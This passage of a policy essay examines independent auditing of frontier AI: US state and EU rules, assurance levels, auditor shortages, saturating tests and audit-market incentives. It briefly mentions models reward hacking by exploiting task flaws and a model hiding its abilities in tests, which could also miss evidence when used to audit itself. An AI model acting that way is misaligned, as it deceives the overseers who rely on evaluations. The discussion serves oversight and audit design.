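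Licensed accountants must also register under AB 1405, but California will treat them as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's existing standards and cover the required subject matter. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. Accounting firms gain an early advantage because they don't have to follow a separate set of rules on independence and reporting, though their professional standards were not written for frontier models.

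#### Chatbots for children

Another California law, SB 1119, may require audits sooner. A draft of the bill, which covers companion chatbots, required operators to have an annual independent audit. It gave the Attorney General until 1 January 2028 to write the rules, including those on who could be an auditor, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes the law's time limits for minors and its requirement for safety plans. The law's audit terms may differ from the draft's.

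### Why California dropped earlier audit clauses

California came close to requiring frontier audits a year before Illinois did. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that an Assembly committee added mandatory third-party audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and then approved the bill 9–0. The audits would not have begun until 2030, to give the young audit industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement in September, shortly before sending the bill to Governor Newsom.

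Other bills also lost their audit clauses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July 2026, lists SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 503, on bias in healthcare AI. An earlier version of AB 1064, on chatbots for children, had an audit clause too, and Newsom later vetoed the bill. AB 1018, which covers automated systems for important decisions about people, still had an audit clause in July and was waiting for a Senate vote.

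The committee based its explanation on a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposing AB 1405. The groups called the AI audit industry "virtually non-existent" and objected that it had no common procedures, no binding rules of professional conduct and too few resources for complex audits. The committee inferred that legislators wanted audits but had no way to decide who was fit to perform them. On this account, SB 813 and AB 1405 lay the groundwork for a later mandate.

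I think this is only a partial explanation. The trade groups' complaint was accurate, but they had an interest in making it, and a four-year delay had already partly addressed it. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* lists several other late changes that weakened SB 53 before it reached Newsom's desk, including a cut in the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million. That pattern looks more like general bargaining with industry than a specific worry about unqualified auditors.

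The Chamber also opposed a summer 2026 version of SB 813 that would have set up a seven-member commission to write standards. The Chamber argued that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field, and that the legal force of those standards was unclear. These were reasonable objections to the design. The final law has no commission and relies on an existing agency, which must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

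By then some developers had changed their position. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to the committee. Illinois passed the law without waiting for a registry or a set of standards. It gave auditors about a year and a half to prepare, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes as time to build the expertise the law will need.

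### Proposals that could go further

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require audits of large frontier developers. Other states have taken up the subject in bills such as Virginia's HB 797, Connecticut's SB 5 and Ohio's HB 628.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It creates no duties unless Congress enacts it. The draft would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs and set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules. Twice a year, each large frontier developer would have to retain a licensed IVO to verify its compliance and judge whether its safety framework was adequate. Judging adequacy goes well beyond the Illinois audit. IVOs would have access to personnel and unredacted documents, and the Center could refer problems to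 the Attorney General.

In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an even stricter system, in which qualified third parties would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's accompanying plan would let evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer and includes exploring government or pooled funding for their work.

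*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published in November 2026, adds proposals for evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to stop risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These remain one company leader's proposals for legislation. They would change the outside examiner's role from reporting on a developer's promises to being part of a system that decides whether the developer may proceed.

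### The EU's two routes for high-risk systems

The AI Act applies to far more companies than the American laws, because it regulates uses of AI as well as the most powerful models. An annex lists eight areas in which certain uses count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. In every area except biometrics, the maker does the conformity assessment itself.

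Sieve falls under employment. Its maker has to check its own quality management system, the procedures it uses to design, test and correct the product. It must also check that the technical documentation shows Sieve meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. No outsider has to review Sieve before it goes on sale, though the authorities can investigate later.

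Makers of high-risk biometric systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd, can choose between self-assessment and a notified body if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. If the standards don't exist, or a maker applies them only in part, it must use a notified body. Late standards would therefore send more business to notified bodies when they are least ready for it. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place.

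A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can demand access to the training data, and can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the maker's. It may inspect the model itself only when other ways of checking have proved insufficient. A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, with periodic audits during that time. The maker needs a new assessment if it substantially modifies the system, unless it planned and documented the changes at the first assessment.

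AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check. For example, EU law on medical devices already requires most software that reads medical scans to go through a notified body. The maker follows the usual procedure for that product, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time. If the law on the product lets the maker skip the outside check by following standards, the maker can do so only if it also follows harmonised standards for all the AI requirements.

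The amendments known as the digital omnibus postponed these duties. High-risk uses on the list, including Sieve's, now come under the rules on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI in regulated products does so on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A system already on the market by its deadline generally stays outside the rules until its maker significantly changes the design. This gives Sieve's maker a reason to launch before the deadline, although a product that changes every two weeks may not keep the exemption for long.

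#### General-purpose models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model like Orrery poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model and reduce the risks, but the Act does not require outside evaluators.

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) to help show compliance. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer does not need external evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it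 decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it means a shortage excuses the developer from using one. Signatories also promise to give some outside evaluators free access to their models after release. None of this is an audit of the company. The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

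### How many firms each rule reaches

In Illinois, large frontier developers must file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed, which will give a reliable count of the companies that must be audited there. *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a guide by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as likely to be covered. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX's AI division and a few large Chinese developers could bring the total to between 5 and 15, depending on how much computing power each used and whether it operates in the state.

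The European figures below are estimates, accurate only to an order of magnitude, because makers have not yet had to register their systems and many do not know whether theirs are high-risk. The table leaves out the older algorithm audits under New York City's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Who is checked | By whom | How often | From when | Firms reached (estimate) |
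|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted | Large frontier developers | Independent third party, paid by the developer | Every year | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | 5–15 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, enacted | Nobody is obliged to have an audit | IVOs and registered auditors | No set interval | IVO criteria by 1 January 2028; compulsory registration of auditors from 1 January 2029 | No auditees directly |
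| California SB 1119, enacted; audit terms from an earlier draft | Operators of companion chatbots | Independent auditor under the Attorney General's rules | Every year | Rules due by 1 January 2028 | Dozens |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Large frontier developers | Federally licensed IVO | Twice a year | No date | 5–15 |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems | Makers of high-risk systems | Notified body, or the maker if it fully applies harmonised standards | Before sale and after substantial changes; periodic audits if a notified body is used | 2 December 2027 | Dozens to a few hundred |
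| EU AI Act, other listed uses such as hiring | Makers of high-risk systems | The maker itself | Before sale and after substantial changes | 2 December 2027 | Thousands |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Makers of products that already need an outside check | Usually a notified body | Before sale and after substantial changes, with later checks under the product's own rules | 2 August 2028 | Hundreds to a few thousand |
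| EU code of practice, voluntary | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | As part of each model's risk assessment | Underlying duties since 2 August 2025 | 5–15 |

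## Are there enough qualified auditors to keep up with new models?

There are probably enough experts to audit each large frontier developer once a year, but far too few to examine every major model thoroughly. The Illinois mandate will cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but each may release several models a year, and a team can need months to examine one company properly.

The hours of audit work needed in a year are the number of firms, times the number of audited events at each firm, times the expert hours per event. An event might be a yearly examination of the company, a new model or a serious incident. The hours available are the number of qualified people times the hours each can spend on audits. Lawmakers can control how many firms and events the rules cover. The hours per event depend mostly on how much confidence the audit has to provide.

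### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as a scale of that confidence.

At AAL-1, a small team might spend a few weeks auditing Orrery. The team queries several versions through the API, switches the safety filters on and off, reads the model's raw reasoning and talks to a few key staff. It takes most of the developer's statements on trust. The team could discover that Orrery writes working attack code in a standard test. It would probably miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, and it could not detect a training run the developer had hidden.

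An AAL-2 audit takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the developer's tests, read samples of the training logs, look into past incidents, and interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams. They also confirm that customers are getting the same model that is being audited. These checks should expose sloppy work, hand-picked test results and policies that nobody follows. The auditors still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

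AAL-3 removes most of that trust. Several accredited auditors stay for years, see everything, monitor the systems continuously and can examine any decision. Someone other than the auditee has to pay them. AAL-4 is for cases where auditors must assume that a rich and determined company will try to cheat. It adds tamper-evident records, computer hardware tests, unannounced inspections and separate teams that check the same facts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might one day need this level to verify an AI safety agreement between the US and China.

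| Level | Access | Labour | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Programming interface and a few internal documents | One small team, a few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Feasible, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the model's internals, logs, safety documents and staff in several departments | A lead auditor, often with specialists, for months | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026 if companies invested in common methods and the protection of secrets |
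| AAL-3, high | All systems, decisions and relevant staff | Several auditors and many subcontractors, for years | Several million dollars a year | Not yet; perhaps early 2027 with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus hardware and surprise inspections | Several independent teams, continuously | Several million dollars a year | Not yet; perhaps late 2027 with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues are very uncertain about the costs. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. The METR and Apollo teams now inside Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the access that AAL-2 requires, but each team studies selected questions, not the whole company.

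### Annual audits and release reviews compared

The prices give a rough idea of the labour involved. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, the illustrative figure used earlier for METR and Apollo, the $300,000 price of an inexpensive AAL-1 review pays for nine months of one person's work, and the $1 million price of an AAL-2 audit pays for two and a half years. If each specialist can spend 1,200 hours a year on audits, with the rest going to training, building tests and administration, the review takes 900 hours and the audit takes 3,000. These estimates are a little high because some of the money would go on computing.

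The number of releases can be estimated from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of how models perform on METR's tests. Between August 2025 and May 2026, METR added five Anthropic models and five OpenAI models, not counting one that OpenAI released for anyone to download. That is six to seven a year for each company. The true pace was faster, because METR had not measured Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The middle cases below assume six releases a year per company.

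| Case | Firms | Events per firm per year | Hours per event | Total hours | Full-time experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit, narrow scope | 5 | 1 | 1,500 | 7,500 | 6 |
| Annual audit at AAL-2 | 10 | 1 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 25 |
| AAL-1 review of every major release | 10 | 6 | 900 | 54,000 | 45 |
| AAL-2 review of every major release | 10 | 6 | 3,000 | 180,000 | 150 |
| The same with more firms and faster releases | 15 | 12 | 3,000 | 540,000 | 450 |

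The supply is harder to estimate. If ten organisations could each provide eight people qualified to examine a frontier model, those 80 experts would have 96,000 hours for audits. Many of them also do research, and if that took half of this time, 48,000 hours would be left. That would be enough for an AAL-2 audit of ten developers every year, but not quite enough for a light review of every release. If every release needed an AAL-2 review, it would cover about a quarter of the work.

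Even the largest case requires only 450 people, fewer than many individual accounting offices employ. But these auditors need rare skills and the developers' trust, and the rules may require them before anyone has trained them.

Yearly totals also don't show peaks in demand. Finishing a 900-hour review in three weeks takes seven or eight people working full time. If three developers release models in the same month, their reviews need about 23 people at once. Without that many, either the auditors have to rush or the developers have to wait, and a developer whose rival is about to launch will press the auditors to rush.

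Opponents of the Illinois law made capacity their main objection. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told legislators in May that the auditing profession could not feasibly meet the mandate. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* responds that auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the audit is relatively modest, because it only checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The Illinois audit resembles the first or second row of the table, and a few dozen people could do it, which supports the NYU centre's position on headcount. NetChoice has a better case on the lack of standards, which hiring more auditors would not fix.

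### Why experts are hard to find

Each kind of firm that might do frontier audits lacks something the work requires. James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company and would benefit from demand for audits, compare the candidates in The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026). The Malackowskis think large accounting firms can hire technical staff but will find it harder to fit that expertise into a method that meets the profession's standards and independence rules. They add that evaluation laboratories are used to testing models, not certifying compliance, and that many have research ties to the developers, which they describe as the one arrangement the Illinois law forbids. That overstates the law, which bans a financial interest, because a research partnership need not involve one.

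Developers and evaluators hire from the same small group of people, and developers can offer shares as well as a salary. Many experts already hold such shares, and Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. They propose barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company being audited and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Someone who has just left a developer could do a narrow technical job on a larger audit instead of leading it. Even this can be difficult, because former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares quickly.

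Another independence rule fits this market badly. In other fields, auditors may have to keep each client below 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An audit firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten clients of equal size to keep each at 10%. There may be only about ten of these developers in the world, in which case two such audit firms could not both comply. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for frontier AI, or that auditors could stay under it by doing other work too.

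Auditing some risks requires even rarer knowledge. Testing whether Orrery could help somebody make a biological weapon requires a biologist to write the questions and judge whether an odd-looking answer would work in a laboratory. The questions and answers may be too dangerous to publish, so outsiders cannot easily learn from them or improve them. More qualified testers are available in cybersecurity, because companies have paid outsiders to break into their networks for years. Those testers would still have to learn about attacks specific to AI, such as slipping harmful examples into a model's training data.

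Arranging access also takes up experts' time. METR has to set up access controls for each unreleased model and work out why its programming interface behaves differently from the last model's. Internal evidence can be hard to interpret, too. In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to piece it together. A less experienced auditor might have missed the ambiguity.

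Regulators with a legal right to access models still need staff to audit them. The EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 people, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If all 36 did only AAL-2 audits, they could complete about 14 a year on the assumptions above, but they also have other duties under the Act.

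Computing costs grow with the difficulty of the tests. METR has a model attempt each task six times, about 1,000 runs in total, each of which can involve many steps. Longer tasks use more computing time per run, and an auditor who wants to know the most harm a model could do has to give it enough computing time to perform at its best. Free use of the developer's model lowers these costs, but it makes the auditor dependent on the developer for another part of the work.

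### Tests that models outgrow

Evaluators must also keep replacing their tests. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May it had to warn readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

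A test stops being useful when a model succeeds at so many of its tasks that the few remaining ones cannot show how much further the model's abilities go. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). An auditor could not use that result to tell whether the model was below a limit of, say, 40 hours.

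METR therefore built longer tasks and others that are harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) described the abilities relevant to AI research as both improving fast and getting harder to measure. On METR's original tests, the length of task that the best models could complete had doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the length grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. If models have just reached the 16-hour limit of a set of tests, the set would need tasks of about 128 hours, or just over three weeks of full-time work, to last another year. To last two years, it would need tasks that take a person about six months.

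Tests of longer tasks would soon become absurdly expensive to build. METR estimates the length of most tasks by paying skilled people, usually several per task, to complete them. If a task took six months, the testers would still be working on it when developers released their next models.

Tasks without a checkable answer avoid part of this problem, because they can be hard without being long. METR has asked models to design new evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. These tasks take up expert time in another way, because a qualified person has to judge each result. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

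When a model outgrows a test, the auditor's work also changes. While Orrery fails most questions about growing pathogens, its developer can argue that the model knows too little to be dangerous. Once it answers them all, the auditor has to examine the safeguards instead, including the filters, user monitoring and protection of the model's files. This takes longer than asking a set of questions, and the auditor must repeat parts of it whenever the developer changes a filter. More capable models are therefore likely to increase the hours per audit as well as the number of audits.

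### Notified bodies and the medical device precedent

The EU faces a different version of the shortage. Its notified bodies will mostly check ordinary products that contain AI, such as software that reads medical scans, and there could be hundreds or a few thousand such products. If 1,000 products each need 100 hours from someone who understands machine learning, the notified bodies will need about 83 of these specialists, or 250 if each product needs 300 hours. Many of the specialists must also understand the product, and much of the work will arrive shortly before the August 2028 deadline.

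A similar system in the EU developed a backlog. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation tightened the rules after a scandal over faulty breast implants. Notified bodies, which certify devices, had to apply again under stricter requirements, and fewer of them qualified. At the same time, manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on sale, so applications piled up. In 2023 the EU gave makers of many older devices several more years, on certain conditions, because it feared that hospitals would lose products they relied on.

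The stricter designation was a reasonable response to the scandal, but the EU made a mistake by reducing the number of checkers while requiring more checks. The extension kept devices in hospitals, but it also let older products stay on sale without meeting the new standard. This was unfair to manufacturers that had paid early to comply, and may have encouraged others to wait.

The medical device sector's notified bodies will also assess AI in medical devices. The AI Act's postponed deadlines give them more time to hire, and the exemption for systems already on the market will spread out some of the demand. A sensible regulator would designate notified bodies well before manufacturers need them and publish waiting times, so that any shortage is visible before the deadline.

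### Getting more from the same experts

Auditors can save the most time by adapting their checks to the type of change. Brundage and colleagues would have them check things that change quickly more often than things that change slowly. Auditors would look at management and safety culture once or twice a year, review a training run, release or incident when it happens, and use software to watch for small daily changes in the model's behaviour.

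Suppose two of Orrery's six annual releases are important enough for a 900-hour review and the other four each get a quick 150-hour check. Adding the 3,000-hour annual audit brings the total to 5,400 hours. Ten such developers would need 45 experts, compared with 70 if every release got 900 hours. The saving depends on someone deciding which releases are important. Financial auditors have accepted ways to judge which errors are large enough to matter, but AI auditors have no agreed measure of how much a model must change before it needs another review. If developers make that decision alone, they will be tempted to classify important releases as minor.

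Auditors can also reuse evidence. If one team checked in March how Orrery's developer protects the model's files, another team reviewing a new version in May can rely on that work if nothing relevant has changed. Sieve's auditor could accept a report on Orrery's security instead of asking for access that Orrery's developer would refuse. A report holds only for the version and settings examined, so reuse is risky when a change is hard to see, such as a new tool connected to an otherwise unchanged model. An audit that several regulators accept would save more time, but that requires legal agreements as well as good records.

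Shared test suites spread the cost of writing questions and make results comparable across developers, but they also give developers more reason to cheat. Evaluators can plant distinctive text in the questions to check later whether a model was trained on them, and can ask developers to promise not to keep or train on the tests. It would still be unwise for every auditor to use the same suite, because any problem it missed could then go undetected across the whole industry.

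Consortia may be the quickest way to increase supply. An accounting firm could lead the audit, check the records, run most of the interviews and sign the report, while evaluation laboratories tested the model and biologists joined for a few weeks. If general auditors could do 60% of a 3,000-hour audit, each audit would need only 1,200 hours from scarce specialists. Ten developers would then need ten full-time specialists instead of 25. The lead auditor has to understand the technical work well enough to take responsibility for it. Otherwise the public would be relying on the accounting firm's reputation when an unfamiliar subcontractor had made the technical judgements.

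### Can AI systems do the auditing?

Software already does much of the routine work. The 1,000 or so runs in a METR measurement could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the testing system breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to review suspicious results. Some models get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches, and its own staff to flag possible cases. Several people then check the flagged runs and settle the scores.

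Faster software would not shorten an evaluation much unless it also replaced the human review. If human review takes nine days of a ten-day evaluation, making the automated part instantaneous would save one day.

AI systems have so far been weaker at deciding what to test. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. According to the same article, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two results are hard to reconcile, but models are clearly improving, so it would be rash to plan the audit system on the assumption that they will still be poor at this in 2028.

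A capable model could read thousands of internal messages, compare them with the developer's public statements and list the contradictions for a person to check. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive for auditors to see directly. The auditors would then have to trust that the summary was accurate and left out nothing important.

If auditors use Orrery to help audit Orrery, a model that hides its abilities in tests might also overlook evidence of this in the records. A rival's model would avoid that risk, but few developers would let a competitor's system read their secrets. Auditors could run an openly available model on their own computers, though it might be less capable than the one under audit. They would need to test whichever model they chose by planting known problems and counting how many it found.

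Automation may not make audits cheaper. Brundage and colleagues expect it to reduce some costs, but think auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the consequences of missing a problem grow. That would be a good use of the money, because the scarce experts could then concentrate on the few findings that need judgement. A person would still have to sign the report and answer for it.

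### Britain's attempt to build a profession

The UK has the most developed public plan for training AI auditors. Before publishing its 2025 roadmap, the government considered raising quality by certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods, or accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with the professionals. It judged the market too young for the other two options, partly because firms offer such different services and partly because certifying a method could lead people to think experts agreed on it when they did not. Some certificates in AI assurance were already on sale, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

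The consortium that will do this work began in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it. The trade association techUK, which leads the consortium's industry group, listed three tasks for the first year in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The members will write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills each kind of assurance work requires, and set out what information auditors need from clients. A certification scheme for individuals could follow, probably starting with auditors.

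All three tasks were still under way in September, according to *One year on* (2026), techUK's notice for a late September conference on the roadmap's progress. techUK wrote that the sector still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to set standards. The clearest result so far is the National Physical Laboratory's Centre for AI Measurement, which is supposed to make measurements of AI systems more reliable and bring testing tools to market faster. The £11 million innovation fund was due to take its first applications in spring 2026, but the notice still described it as opening.

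This is slow compared with the pace of new models, although a profession needs some of these foundations. The fund pays for new assurance methods, not directly for trainees. After the consortium agrees on the skills, colleges and companies will have to design courses, students will have to take them, and graduates will need experience before they should lead an audit. Very little of that is likely to happen before the first Illinois audits begin in January 2028.

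The British scheme will probably help buyers of ordinary audits first. Somebody who already works in data science or internal auditing could learn to examine Sieve within months, and the supermarket chain would have a better way to tell a competent auditor from a bad one. Frontier auditors need practice on frontier models, which a college cannot provide without a developer's permission. Developers and evaluators could add a few trainees to each embedded team. If ten teams each trained two people a year, there would be 40 more frontier auditors after two years, a 50% increase on the 80 assumed above.

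## Does competition among auditors raise or lower their standards?

With more auditors available, Orrery's developer could ask three firms for quotes, and each firm would have a reason to work faster and charge less. The firms might also find different problems, so a developer that hired only METR could miss what Apollo would have caught. Having several firms also makes the system safer if one of them has a fault in its testing software, loses its best staff or falls out with a client.

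Competition can lower standards because the developer being audited chooses its auditor. A restaurant that serves bad food loses business because its customers eat the food, but an audit firm's customer may prefer a bad audit, and the people who rely on the audit see only a signed report. If Orrery is safe, a careful auditor and a careless one will reach the same verdict, and readers cannot tell them apart. Without asking for a favour, the developer can ask each firm how it would handle an awkward matter, such as a risk the developer wants to leave out of scope, and hire the firm whose answer it likes best, which accountants call opinion shopping.

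### When strictness pays

A simple model shows when an audit firm gains from being strict. Suppose the firm finds a serious weakness in a client's safety controls. It can report the weakness or describe it as minor.

Reporting it properly takes extra staff time, which costs *c*. There is also a chance *s* that the client leaves, taking *V*, the profit the firm expected from that client in future years. If the firm plays the weakness down instead, there is a chance *d* that the truth comes out. The firm then loses *L*, which is the future profit from all its clients plus any fine or damages. Strictness pays when

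*d* × *L* > *s* × *V* + *c*

In an example with invented figures, an audit firm has ten clients, each worth $1 million in future profit, and would face a $1 million fine, so *L* is $11 million. Following up a serious problem costs $200,000.

| Case | Chance of exposure (*d*) | Chance the client leaves (*s*) | Value of the client (*V*) | Expected loss from leniency | Gain from leniency | Better choice |
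|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few rivals | 5% | 30% | $1 million | $550,000 | $500,000 | Strict |
| Many rivals | 5% | 80% | $1 million | $550,000 | $1 million | Lenient |
| Few rivals, but profits halve | 5% | 30% | $500,000 | $300,000 | $350,000 | Lenient |
| One client brings in 60% of profit | 5% | 30% | $6 million | $550,000 | $2 million | Lenient |
| Weak detection | 1% | 30% | $1 million | $110,000 | $500,000 | Lenient |
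| Many rivals, better detection | 10% | 80% | $1 million | $1.1 million | $1 million | Strict |

More rivals tempt auditors to be lenient because an unhappy client has somewhere else to go. Lower prices also give an audit firm less reason to protect its reputation. If its profits halve, the firm loses less when it angers a client, but it also loses less if its whole business collapses, and a proper investigation costs as much as before.

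Having a dominant client changes the answer most. An auditor with such a client would benefit from being strict only if the chance of exposure were above 18%, compared with about 4.5% for an auditor with ten equal clients and few rivals.

Competition can also raise standards by making lenient auditors more likely to be exposed. An auditor who takes over a client next year may find what the last one missed, and has good reason to report it. If this doubles the chance of exposure from 5% to 10%, strictness is more profitable than leniency even with many rivals. The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep many auditors honest even when leniency would be more profitable, but it would be unwise to build a market that depends on them.

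### Rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and the companies usually pay for the ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, which allowed Becker and Milbourn (2011) to test whether the two older agencies behaved differently where they faced more competition (*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*).

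The older agencies gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch had a larger market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points larger, the increase was equivalent to moving about one company in five up a step, such as from A− to A, or about one in nine after stricter statistical controls. The ratings were also less informative to investors. The link between ratings and bond yields was a third weaker in an industry at the 75th percentile of Fitch's market share than in one at the 25th.

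The largest effect was on how well ratings predicted defaults. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with the safer "investment grade" ratings, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high. These figures come from one version of the analysis and cover only Standard & Poor's ratings.

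Becker and Milbourn think these results arose because the older agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, expected lower future profits and so had less reason to protect their reputations, as in the third row of the table. Opinion shopping probably doesn't explain the results, because the two agencies rated almost every public US corporate bond, even if the issuer refused to pay. A company therefore could not escape a bad rating by going to Fitch.

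Fitch might instead have grown in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it grew faster where borrowing or profits were increasing, and the bonds Fitch rated tended to have lower ratings from its rivals. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the question with different controls for hidden causes of Fitch's growth and found no link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings.

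Evidence on government debt ratings is also mixed. Between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave countries higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share, according to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*. Pressure from regulators made agencies less tempted to inflate ratings to win business.

Becker and Milbourn also cite markets where competition helped. Insurers' ratings became more informative when Standard & Poor's entered a market that a single agency had dominated. Competition among stock analysts also seems to improve their work. Investors pay indirectly for the analysts' recommendations they use, and can often see within months whether a forecast was right, whereas a bond rating may take ten or twenty years to prove wrong.

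### Garages that test exhaust emissions

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied. Since garages cannot compete on price, they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Those customers are valuable because most of the money is in later repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and found that a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

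Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's age, mileage, make and model. Since 7% of cars failed, this turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first nearby rival had about three times the average effect, and additional rivals kept raising the pass rate up to about the sixth. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had faced a nearby competitor.

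Several comparisons suggest that garages competed for customers by being lenient. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also did not change the results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

The most useful comparison for AI is between older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that take time to recover. Cars from 2000 or earlier could be tested with two indicators still unset, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made cheating harder. Each rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on newer ones. This small change to the test nearly removed an effect that had persisted despite years of enforcement. In 2010 alone,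 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Each nearby rival raised new garages' pass rates about four times as much as established garages'. With no rivals nearby, however, new garages were stricter than established ones. Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open.

### Four large accounting firms

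The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its client Enron, an energy company, failed. That left four firms to audit nearly all large listed companies. This loss of competition might have raised standards if competition weakens auditors, or lowered them if it keeps auditors honest.

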